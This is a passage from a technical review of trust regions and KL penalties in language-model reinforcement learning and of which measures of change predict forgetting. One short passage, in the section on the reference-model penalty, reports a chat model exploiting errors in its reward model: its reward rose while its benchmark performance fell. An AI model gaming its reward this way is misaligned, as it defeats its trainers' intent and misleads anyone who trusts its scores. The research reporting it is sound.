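where ρ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits s, with later visits discounted. Using the new policy's visit frequencies would make the formula exact, but the data contain only the old ones. L and η have the same value and the same gradient at π_old, so a small enough step that raises L also raises η. To find out how small, they proved that

η(π) ≥ L(π) − C · maxₛ KL( π_old(·|s) || π(·|s) ), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

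and ε is the size of the largest advantage.

The proof starts from α, the largest TV between the two policies in any state. One can run the policies side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate accounts correctly for their first disagreement and is wrong only if they disagree again, which makes the error proportional to α². Since TV² never exceeds KL, KL can replace α² in the bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee also holds with KL's arguments reversed.

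The right-hand side of the bound equals η(π_old) when π = π_old. A policy that maximizes it therefore can't be worse than the old one, and repeating the maximization gives policies that never get worse, provided the advantages are exact.

But the steps are too small to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600. The surrogate can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the largest TV, so the penalty outweighs any possible gain once the KL in some state passes about 0.000013 nats. This threshold is the same for every ε.

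### From a penalty to a limit

Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit. TRPO maximizes L while keeping the KL, averaged over the states the old policy visited, below a number δ. They used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, nearly 800 times the largest KL the penalty would have allowed in any state. They chose a limit instead of a smaller penalty because no single coefficient worked reliably, and they limited the average KL instead of the maximum because nobody can check every state. TRPO finds the step by searching along the natural gradient direction.

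The same paper shows that limiting weight movement instead gives the ordinary policy gradient. So ordinary training also limits its steps, but by the distance between weights, which does not appear in the bound.

In the experiments, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, with five runs per method. TRPO learned all three gaits. A natural gradient method with a fixed multiplier, tuned by trying several values, did well on the two easier problems in the set but never learned to hop or walk forward. On a pole-balancing problem small enough to limit the maximum KL, limiting the maximum led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average. These results support enforcing a KL limit at every update, but they don't test KL against weight distance, because none of the methods limited Euclidean distance.

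*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that a limit on the average KL also bounds how much worse an update can make the policy. The bound is very loose. Let ε′ be the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With a KL limit of δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the theorem limits the drop in performance to about 1,400 ε′, but the drop can never exceed 100 ε′. At these settings, the theory explains why the limit is on the average KL, but the evidence that 0.01 is a good value comes from experiments.

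### PPO and the ratio of one token

TRPO's calculations with the Fisher matrix are expensive for large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a cheaper method, PPO, after finding that ordinary gradient steps with a fixed KL penalty were not enough. For each sampled action, PPO maximizes

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If the advantage is positive, training raises the action's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, where the gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8. Most language-model training now uses some form of this rule. In the popular variant GRPO, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, often divided by the group's standard deviation.

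The probability ratio r is only a proxy for divergence. The total variation distance (TV) in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, but PPO uses only one sampled action. Clipping also stops a token's own update from changing its probability further but doesn't reverse the change already made, so updates to other tokens can still increase it through the weights they share. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, whereas a KL penalty does so implicitly.

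The proxy is especially poor for language models because their vocabularies contain many very unlikely tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The last column shows the KL after merging all other tokens into one outcome.

| Change in the sampled token | Ratio | Does PPO clip it? | Probability moved | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
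| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 | 0.18 |

PPO blocks the change that moves about a hundredth of the probability and allows the one that moves about a fifth.

### Limiting the divergence itself

Qi and colleagues kept PPO's structure but replaced its ratio test with a divergence test. Their method, DPPO, drops a token's gradient if the update would push its probability further from the old value and the divergence in that state already exceeds a threshold. To save memory, it usually groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, so TV becomes the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

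They also derived bounds for language models, because the original C becomes infinite when γ = 1, the usual choice for text. Let L′ be the gain that the old data predict, T the maximum length of a response and ξ the size of the largest reward. Then

actual gain ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)·(largest TV)²

actual gain ≥ L′ − 4ξ·(expected sum of the TVs at each token)

In the two-token example, raising A from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a predicted gain of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.04 in the first bound. The bound therefore guarantees a gain of 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.10. For long responses, both bounds are much weaker. The first can guarantee an improvement only if the TV stays below 1/(T − 1) in every state, or about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. The second can never guarantee an improvement, because L′ is at most 2ξ times the same sum of TVs, so it only limits the size of a possible loss. DPPO's thresholds are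 0.15 to 0.2 for TV and 0.05 for KL, which are too loose for the first bound to guarantee an improvement over long responses, so the case for DPPO also depends on experiments.

In the most informative experiment, a stability test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,460 maths problems that it was already known to be able to solve, so a stable method should reach 100 percent accuracy on them. Most systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Methods with no trust region let this mismatch grow until performance collapsed, while DPPO kept it small and achieved nearly perfect rewards.

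Language-model training of this kind uses learning rates of around one millionth, so each step moves the weights very little, yet training without a trust region still collapsed. Some methods measure the ratio from probabilities that the training program has recomputed with the old weights, rather than from the probabilities that produced the responses. Switching DPPO to the recomputed probabilities was enough to make training collapse, even though both sets of probabilities come from the same weights, at distance zero.

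Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of updates. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. These were at most 0.5 percent of all updates. Blocking them stabilized training, but blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not.

In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing PPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit on the probability ratio helped little, and removing only the lower limit led to fast early progress that later reversed, so removing both worked best. In a similar run, the tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning.

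In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME, a US mathematics competition, than two widely used alternatives. These were GRPO with Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit on the ratio, and CISPO, which keeps the gradient of every token. Each alternative collapsed in at least one experiment.

These runs support only half of the criticism of PPO. Most of the TV runs used a threshold of 0.2, which would allow the drop from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO's lower limit lets a token with probability p lose at most 0.2p, so a TV threshold of 0.2 is never stricter than PPO for a falling token. For rising tokens, it is stricter only for those starting at about 0.74 to 0.80. The TV version's advantage in those runs must come mainly from letting rare tokens change more. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, does limit likely tokens more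 than PPO does, letting a token at 0.99 fall only to about 0.92.

### Other ways to enforce the limit

Two other papers keep KL as the measure but change how training enforces the limit. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) computes the new distribution at each token and, if its KL from the old one is too large, replaces it with the nearest distribution inside the limit. The replacement's log-probabilities are a weighted average of the old and new ones, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Unlike clipping, this method keeps a gradient for the tokens it affects. Five to ten tokens usually hold 99.999 percent of the probability, so the method adds little computation.

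The TROLL paper compares the method with clipping on an 8-billion-parameter model, using five training algorithms. On held-out maths problems, replacing clipping with TROLL raised accuracy from 64.0 to 69.1 percent with GRPO and from 60.2 to 71.5 percent with PPO. With GSPO, training with clipping became unstable and accuracy ended at zero, while TROLL reached 70.6 percent. On a broader set of maths tests, the gain with GRPO was only one percentage point. TROLL altered about as many tokens as clipping did, so its higher accuracy did not come simply from restraining more of them.

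*BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) kept clipping but calculated a separate range for each token, the widest that a given KL limit allows. For a token with a probability of 0.08, PPO's upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio allows a rise to 0.096, while a KL limit of 0.05 allows a rise to about 0.19. For a token at 0.8, PPO allows a rise to 0.96, and the same KL limit allows a rise to only about 0.90. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

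| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO | BandPO, looser for likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

The last column shows results for a variant that keeps the extra freedom for rare tokens but gives likely ones the same upper limit as Clip-Higher. Accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is some evidence for the other half of the criticism, that PPO restrains likely tokens too little, though the effect is small.

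The work of Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, counts against KL in particular. Their method, DRPO, replaces DPPO's on-off rule with a gradual one. It multiplies each token's gradient by

1 ± |π − π_old|/δ

with a minus sign if the update moves the token away from its old probability and a plus sign if it moves the token back. Beyond the threshold δ, the first kind of update reverses direction. In six settings DRPO matched or beat every alternative, while ordinary KL and TV penalties did worse. They explain that the gradient of a KL penalty depends on the ratio for each token, which brings back the problem with rare tokens, and that the gradient of a TV penalty switches abruptly. (It is hard to tell how strict their limit was. They give a threshold of 12.5, which in this formula would keep every multiplier between 0.92 and 1.08, so that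 no update could ever reverse.)

Training without a trust region did well in some of these settings, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the six, in one case from 25 to 17 percent. Together, the experiments support limiting the change in output probabilities, but not KL in particular, since limiting the simple difference in one token's probability worked at least as well.

### The penalty toward a reference model

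A limit on each update doesn't limit the total change, because π_old moves along with the model. At 0.01 nats per update, the probability of an answer can go from 1 to 99 percent in about twenty updates. Many training methods therefore add a penalty for divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This penalty keeps the final model close to the original, whereas PPO's trust region keeps the current batch of data usable, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two "similar in spirit".

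A test by Qi and colleagues shows why the second job can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. At step 150, DPPO had raised the chat model's win rate on a separate chat benchmark from 59 to 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for GRPO. By step 450, its reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later versions did worse on the benchmark. The chat model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, even though every update had a divergence limit.

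With the penalty, training maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π||π_ref)

where r is now the reward for a whole response, not a ratio, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β·KL(π||π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales.

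Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy is correct 2.7 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 it is correct 6.9 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.6 percent, at a KL of about 4.6 nats per response. All correct responses have the same reward, so their relative frequencies don't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

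The formula also shows that the penalty protects less against a faulty reward model when β is small. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the odds of that response are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Actual training only approximates this solution. The original GRPO adds a separate penalty at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that an early token's penalty should also include the divergence expected at later tokens, because the early token determines which contexts follow.

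### Which recipes keep the penalty

Some recent training recipes drop this term, for different reasons. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) omits it because a program can check the answers to maths problems, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Removing the reference model also saves memory and computation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty would discourage behaviour that the original model rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used.

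Checkable answers remove only one reason to penalise divergence. A model trained only on maths can still lose other abilities, and a maths reward won't reflect that loss.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the divergence penalty varied by subject, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none at all could give better results. The paper also corrects the k3 estimator so that its gradient is unbiased. The error had been worst for tokens to which the trained model gave a much lower probability than the reference model did.

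*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports the strongest result in favour of the penalty, from reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. Training stayed stable with the penalty. Without it, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training and sampling programs kept growing, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the reward crashed. But DPPO prevented the same growing gap by limiting each update, with no reference term in its objective. The penalty in Ring-Zero may have been making up for a weak trust region, in which case a better trust region might have made the penalty unnecessary.

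Some papers also use "KL penalty" for a term that doesn't involve a reference model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term from GRPO made errors increase over training when rewards came only at the end of a task. That term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, and the models were trained from scratch. The result is evidence for limiting how far each update moves the policy, but it doesn't show whether a trained model should stay close to the original.

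*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the reference penalty only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, so the penalty and the reward never act directly on the same token. It also trains the model to imitate its original answers to general prompts, which has the same gradient as a forward KL penalty on those prompts. Every ten steps, the training program measures forward KL on 170 separate examples, and the researchers check after training whether it stayed below 0.01.

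## Which measure tracks change better when both are tried on the same networks?

Experiments on training methods usually limit one kind of change without recording the other, so they can't show which is the better guide to behaviour. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared the two measures on the same networks, then did so with a convolutional network learning to label the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

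They saved snapshots of the network as it trained. For each pair of snapshots they computed the Euclidean distance between the weights and the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities that the two gave to the same images. The relationship depended on which snapshots they compared:

| Snapshots compared | Relation between the two distances |
|---|---|
| The start of training and each later epoch | Positive, but with a changing ratio |
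| One update and the next | Positive late in training, weaker early |
| One epoch and the next | Negative for most of training |

The last row means that the outputs tended to change less in the epochs (passes through the training data) in which the weights moved furthest. Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the outputs more than it did later. The ratio settled at about the time the test error stopped improving, although the weights and outputs both kept changing.

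They also trained three networks from different random weights on 5,000 of the images. The networks' weights started far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs started nearly the same, changed in the same way for a while and separated only late in training. Weight distance would therefore have been a misleading measure of how these networks were learning.

The network used batch normalization, which lets weights grow or shrink without affecting the outputs, and this could explain part of the mismatch. But the ratio also changed over training in networks without batch normalization. Within a single run, distance from the starting weights is a rough guide to how far the outputs have moved, but distance between the weights at consecutive epochs can be misleading.

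### The direction of a weight change

Two weight changes of equal length can point in different directions, and how closely their directions agree might be a better guide to behaviour than their length. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tested this on small classifiers in *TensorMutation*. Software testers make deliberately faulty copies of a network, for instance by retraining it with the wrong learning rate, to see whether their tests catch the fault. Retraining is slow, so Ahmed and colleagues trained a second network to predict how each fault would change the weights.

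Each predicted copy was compared with the actual retrained one by the cosine similarity of their weight changes (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) and by the overlap between the test inputs that each newly got wrong. Over 697 faults in nine classifiers, the median rank correlation between the two measures within a classifier was 0.34. It was 0.24 for a second version of the predictor, which was also trained to match the direction of the weight change. Across the nine classifiers, the correlation was about −0.1 for both versions, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine points.

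The extra training brought the directions of the weight changes closer together for all nine classifiers, raising the median cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.23, but the overlap in errors improved for only five. Reordered neurons can't explain the weak link between direction and error overlap, because each pair of copies started from the same random weights and the researchers checked that the neurons' positions matched. Most of the cosine similarities were low, so the study provides little evidence about copies whose weight changes nearly coincide.

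### Elastic weight consolidation

A measure of change is most useful if it warns of damage. When engineers train a network on a new task, it often gets worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy holds the important weights in place. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

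loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

Here θᵢ,A is the value of weight i after training on the old task A, Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, computed on task A, and λ sets the strength.

If every Fᵢ were equal, EWC's penalty would be proportional to squared Euclidean distance. If it used the full Fisher matrix instead of only the diagonal, it would be λ times the small-step formula for KL divergence on task A. EWC is therefore intermediate between the two kinds of measure. It penalizes changes to the weights, and does so more heavily for weights that affect the old outputs more.

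EWC differs from KL in that it ignores interactions between weights and keeps F fixed however far the weights move. The two-weight network shows the effect of ignoring interactions. In this example, x = 3 is the only input of task A, and the weights start at (1, 1). With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 0.004 for moving to either (1.1, 1.1) or (1.1, 0.9). The KL divergence is 0.007 nats for the first move and 0.00002 for the second, because the two changes almost cancel in the second move.

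Benjamin and colleagues stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, along with the network's outputs on them, and directly penalized any later distance from those outputs. They tested this on a sequence of eight digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Without protection, the network had almost completely forgotten the first task by the end of the eighth. The output penalty reduced forgetting more than either EWC or ordinary retraining on the same 1,024 examples.

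But a different weight penalty, synaptic intelligence, did better than the output penalty. It scales each weight's movement by an estimate of how much that weight has contributed to lowering the loss. Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own output penalty but took the strengths of the two weight penalties from the original papers. This makes the output penalty's better result than EWC less convincing, and its worse result than synaptic intelligence more convincing. The output penalty did need less memory than either weight penalty.

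### Predicting forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting. They started from a difference between two ways of training a model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own answers.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and with SFT on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. The RL runs had no penalty for divergence from the original model. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT also improved it but weakened earlier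 abilities, most steeply in maths.

ParityMNIST is a small test for comparing measures of change, built because RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times. The network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate, just as many different responses to a question can be right.

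The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on clothing. In the SFT runs, the labels were arbitrary, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The RL runs rewarded any label of the right parity. This gave about 500 networks per method, including those saved partway through training. For each measure of change, the researchers fitted one quadratic curve to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

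| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in the weights, L2 distance is Euclidean distance, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

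In this test, KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than any measure on the weights. Total variation between outputs also had an advantage, though a smaller one. The amount of training can't explain KL's advantage, because longer or more aggressive training also increases weight distance. However, the L2 distance between output probabilities, which is close to the measure that Benjamin and colleagues used, did slightly worse than two of the weight measures.

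One likely reason is that bounded measures level off, so a large change and a far larger one get similar values. If the network starts by giving each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2, and SFT pushes it towards label 0, total variation levels off near 0.8 while forward KL keeps growing. This can't be the whole explanation, since reverse KL also levels off in this example, at about 1.6, and still had an R² of 0.93.

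The table doesn't include plain Euclidean distance, which is what people usually mean by distance between weights. Also, the Fisher-weighted distance used inputs from the old task, whereas KL used inputs from the new one, so the two differ in more than whether they measure weights or outputs. For small steps, Fisher-weighted distance on the old task should approximate KL on the old task, which is almost the same thing as forgetting. Its score of 0.58 suggests that the networks had moved too far for the approximation to hold, or that the estimate of the Fisher matrix was crude.

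Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found direct evidence that approximations made at the start of training can fail over a whole run. For each fact that a model was meant to retain, they measured how small weight changes affected the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on these measurements all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation. EWC relies on a similar local approximation.

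Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 between forward KL and forgetting for the language models. They attribute the lower value to noise in their estimates of both quantities. They give no R² for the other measures on language models, so the ranking in the table is based only on the small network.

### The oracle labels

If divergence on the new task governs forgetting, SFT should forget less when its labels keep the model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on ParityMNIST by working out the closest perfectly accurate distribution for each image. Suppose the original network gives a picture of a 4 these probabilities:

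| Label | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | All odd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Closest accurate distribution | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The closest distribution gives the wrong labels zero probability and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.8. Its reverse KL from the original is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Labelling every even digit 0 is just as accurate but gives a reverse KL of −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

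SFT on labels drawn from this distribution, called the oracle, preserved more of the old task than RL did. In another test, a fresh copy of the network was trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained copy, and it matched that copy on both tasks. RL's advantage therefore came from the distribution it led to and not from the algorithm.

RL tends to stay close because it works similarly to the oracle. The model produces answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely in proportion to how often they already appear. In the chemistry task, two methods that trained on the model's own current answers caused less forgetting than two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original in reverse KL, though they note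 that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

### Sparse updates and number formats

A rival explanation is that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL typically leaves 70 percent or more of a model's weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the BF16 number format. When they repeated the training in 32-bit arithmetic, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

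Rounding can explain why RL training leaves many weights unchanged. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update is around a fortieth of that gap, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the same explanation and finds that the gradients are dense and only the rounded updates are sparse. It also reports that RL needs small learning rates because larger ones made training unstable. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent leaves even more weights unchanged than the usual optimizer, AdamW, probably because AdamW enlarges very small updates.

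RL and SFT still differ when both use the same format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted unchanged weights with a test designed for BF16. SFT had left 2.8 percent of one model's weights unchanged, while two rounds of RL starting from that model left 54 and 36 percent unchanged. These were public models trained on different data, so the gap may reflect the size of the steps as much as the method.

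The two sides are compatible. RL often makes smaller updates, and in BF16 many of those are too small to change the stored weight. But the share of unchanged weights depends on the number format, and the 32-bit runs show that a model doesn't need sparse updates to perform as RL-trained models do. Smaller learning rates are also unlikely to explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, because their SFT and RL runs on language models used overlapping ranges of learning rates.

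### Weaker correlations in language models

Later studies of language models found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained two small models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They used RL, SFT on answers from a larger model, and SFT on the original model's correct answers. The correlation between forward KL on the new task and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52 across the 18 results.

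That figure pools tasks with very different KL scales. KL reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks, probably because the values add up over long responses. Calculated separately for each task from the published results, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Almost all of this correlation comes from the gap between RL, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two forms of SFT, which had more of both. Between the two forms of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six cases, so KL didn't reliably show which had done more damage in this study.

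In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from synthetic news stories (KUP) or biomedical documents (BioASQ). They found that KL on the training documents correlated negatively with the loss of instruction-following and maths ability.

| Model and documents | Instruction following | Maths |
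|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The paper acknowledges that each correlation rests on only six models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, and none of the eight does. The 95 percent interval around −0.55 runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.47, so the data don't show that more divergence goes with less forgetting. But an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, which lies well outside that interval. BioASQ also caused less forgetting than KUP, so there was less variation for any measure to predict.

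Distance between weights sometimes tracks forgetting in language models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared two optimizers on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When all the weights were free to change, training on maths with Muon caused more forgetting than training with Adam. Muon also turned the weight vector further from its original direction, with a cosine distance 5.6 to 7.4 times as large as Adam's on maths and code. In *RAFT* (2026), the training method that caused less forgetting also ended 12.6 percent closer to the original weights. Each result compares only one pair of methods, so together they show that weight distance and forgetting can agree, but not how reliably.

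### Other explanations of forgetting

Chen and colleagues agree that training on a model's own current answers protects old abilities, but they attribute this to the direction of a different KL divergence, between the trained model and an ideal target. SFT minimizes KL(target||model), which penalizes the model for missing outputs the target produces, while RL minimizes KL(model||target), which penalizes it for producing outputs the target doesn't.

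They illustrated this with bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model was a single curve that had to move, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and RL lost 0.70. When the model had a separate curve for each behaviour, SFT lost 0.12 and RL lost almost nothing, because RL moved only the new curve. But RL also began to forget if the new behaviour was far enough away.

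Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-curve picture into theorems. Let β be the share of its probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap and the training data contain only the new one, the SFT loss is

log(1/(1 − β)) + a term that doesn't depend on β

This loss is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model reproduces it perfectly. The RL objective in the theorem, whose target keeps old behaviour at a share α, is smallest at β = α.

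In this theory, RL keeps the old behaviour because its target contains it, while the SFT data do not. The contrast therefore depends less on the direction of KL than it seems. By the paper's formulas, SFT also ends at β = α if old behaviour makes up a share α of its data. The paper's result on replay, which mixes old examples into new training, supports this reading. If replayed examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the model ends at β = λ.

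### Prediction or cause?

Divergence on the new task can't itself damage an old ability, because both result from changes to weights that the two tasks share. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism. In their oracle test, though, they changed the labels and forgetting fell, which shows that labels closer to the model's own answers cause less forgetting in a small network. The labels also affected how the weights moved, so the test doesn't isolate divergence as the cause.

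A result from Chen and colleagues limits even that conclusion. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on the original model's own correct answers to general knowledge questions. This training should have been safe, because discarding the wrong answers is how one samples from the oracle distribution. But the model's KL divergence was also high, at 39.3, compared with 4.1 for RL. Two passes over a fixed sample had evidently moved the model far from the distribution the sample came from. When Chen and colleagues had larger Qwen models produce new answers at the start of every pass, forgetting was mild or absent. So the finished model's divergence correctly indicated forgetting, although the choice of labels did not keep that divergence small.

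If divergence on the new task were the cause, penalizing it should help reliably. The experiments of Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest otherwise. These are their scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the news stories:

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| SFT with LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
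| SFT, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank addition, preserved far more of the model's old abilities than the KL penalty did, but it learned fewer facts. With Llama, the KL penalty slightly worsened the loss of instruction following. DiSC, the paper's own method, uses KL as the main training objective instead of as a penalty. The original model predicts each sentence given the earlier part of the document, and the trained model learns to match those predictions without seeing that earlier part. DiSC scored best on new facts and kept most of the old abilities, so matching a distribution can work well as the main objective even where a penalty has little effect.

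The causal evidence is better for KL measured on the old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence on an old task's inputs limits how much reward the model can lose on that task, much as Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any bounded score. It adds that a KL penalty on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalizing KL on replayed data prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. Benjamin and colleagues had found the same with their stored images and a different output distance.

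These studies suggest that KL on the new task predicts forgetting very well in a small network and roughly in language models. They also suggest that engineers can reduce forgetting by controlling KL on the old tasks. Synaptic intelligence, LoRA and a lower learning rate all reduced forgetting without measuring outputs, so intervening on the weights can also work.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) examines which weights matter for forgetting. It freezes groups of weights at their original values and measures how much less the model forgets. The damage came mostly from the output embeddings of tokens that the new data seldom or never contain. An output embedding is the row of weights that produces one token's logit. Freezing these rows reduced forgetting without hindering learning. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network reduced forgetting by only 0.4 to 12.3 percent in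 five settings, and by 28.5 percent in the smallest Pythia model. Euclidean distance over the whole network counts changes to both groups equally, so a distance restricted to the weights that matter might predict forgetting much better than the weight measures that Shenfeld and colleagues tried.

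## What can a divergence between outputs miss or exaggerate?

KL divergence predicted forgetting better than most measures on the weights, but it measures only the outputs, averaged over chosen probe inputs. It can stay near zero when a model has changed in ways that matter, or become large when the model still does the same job equally well.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

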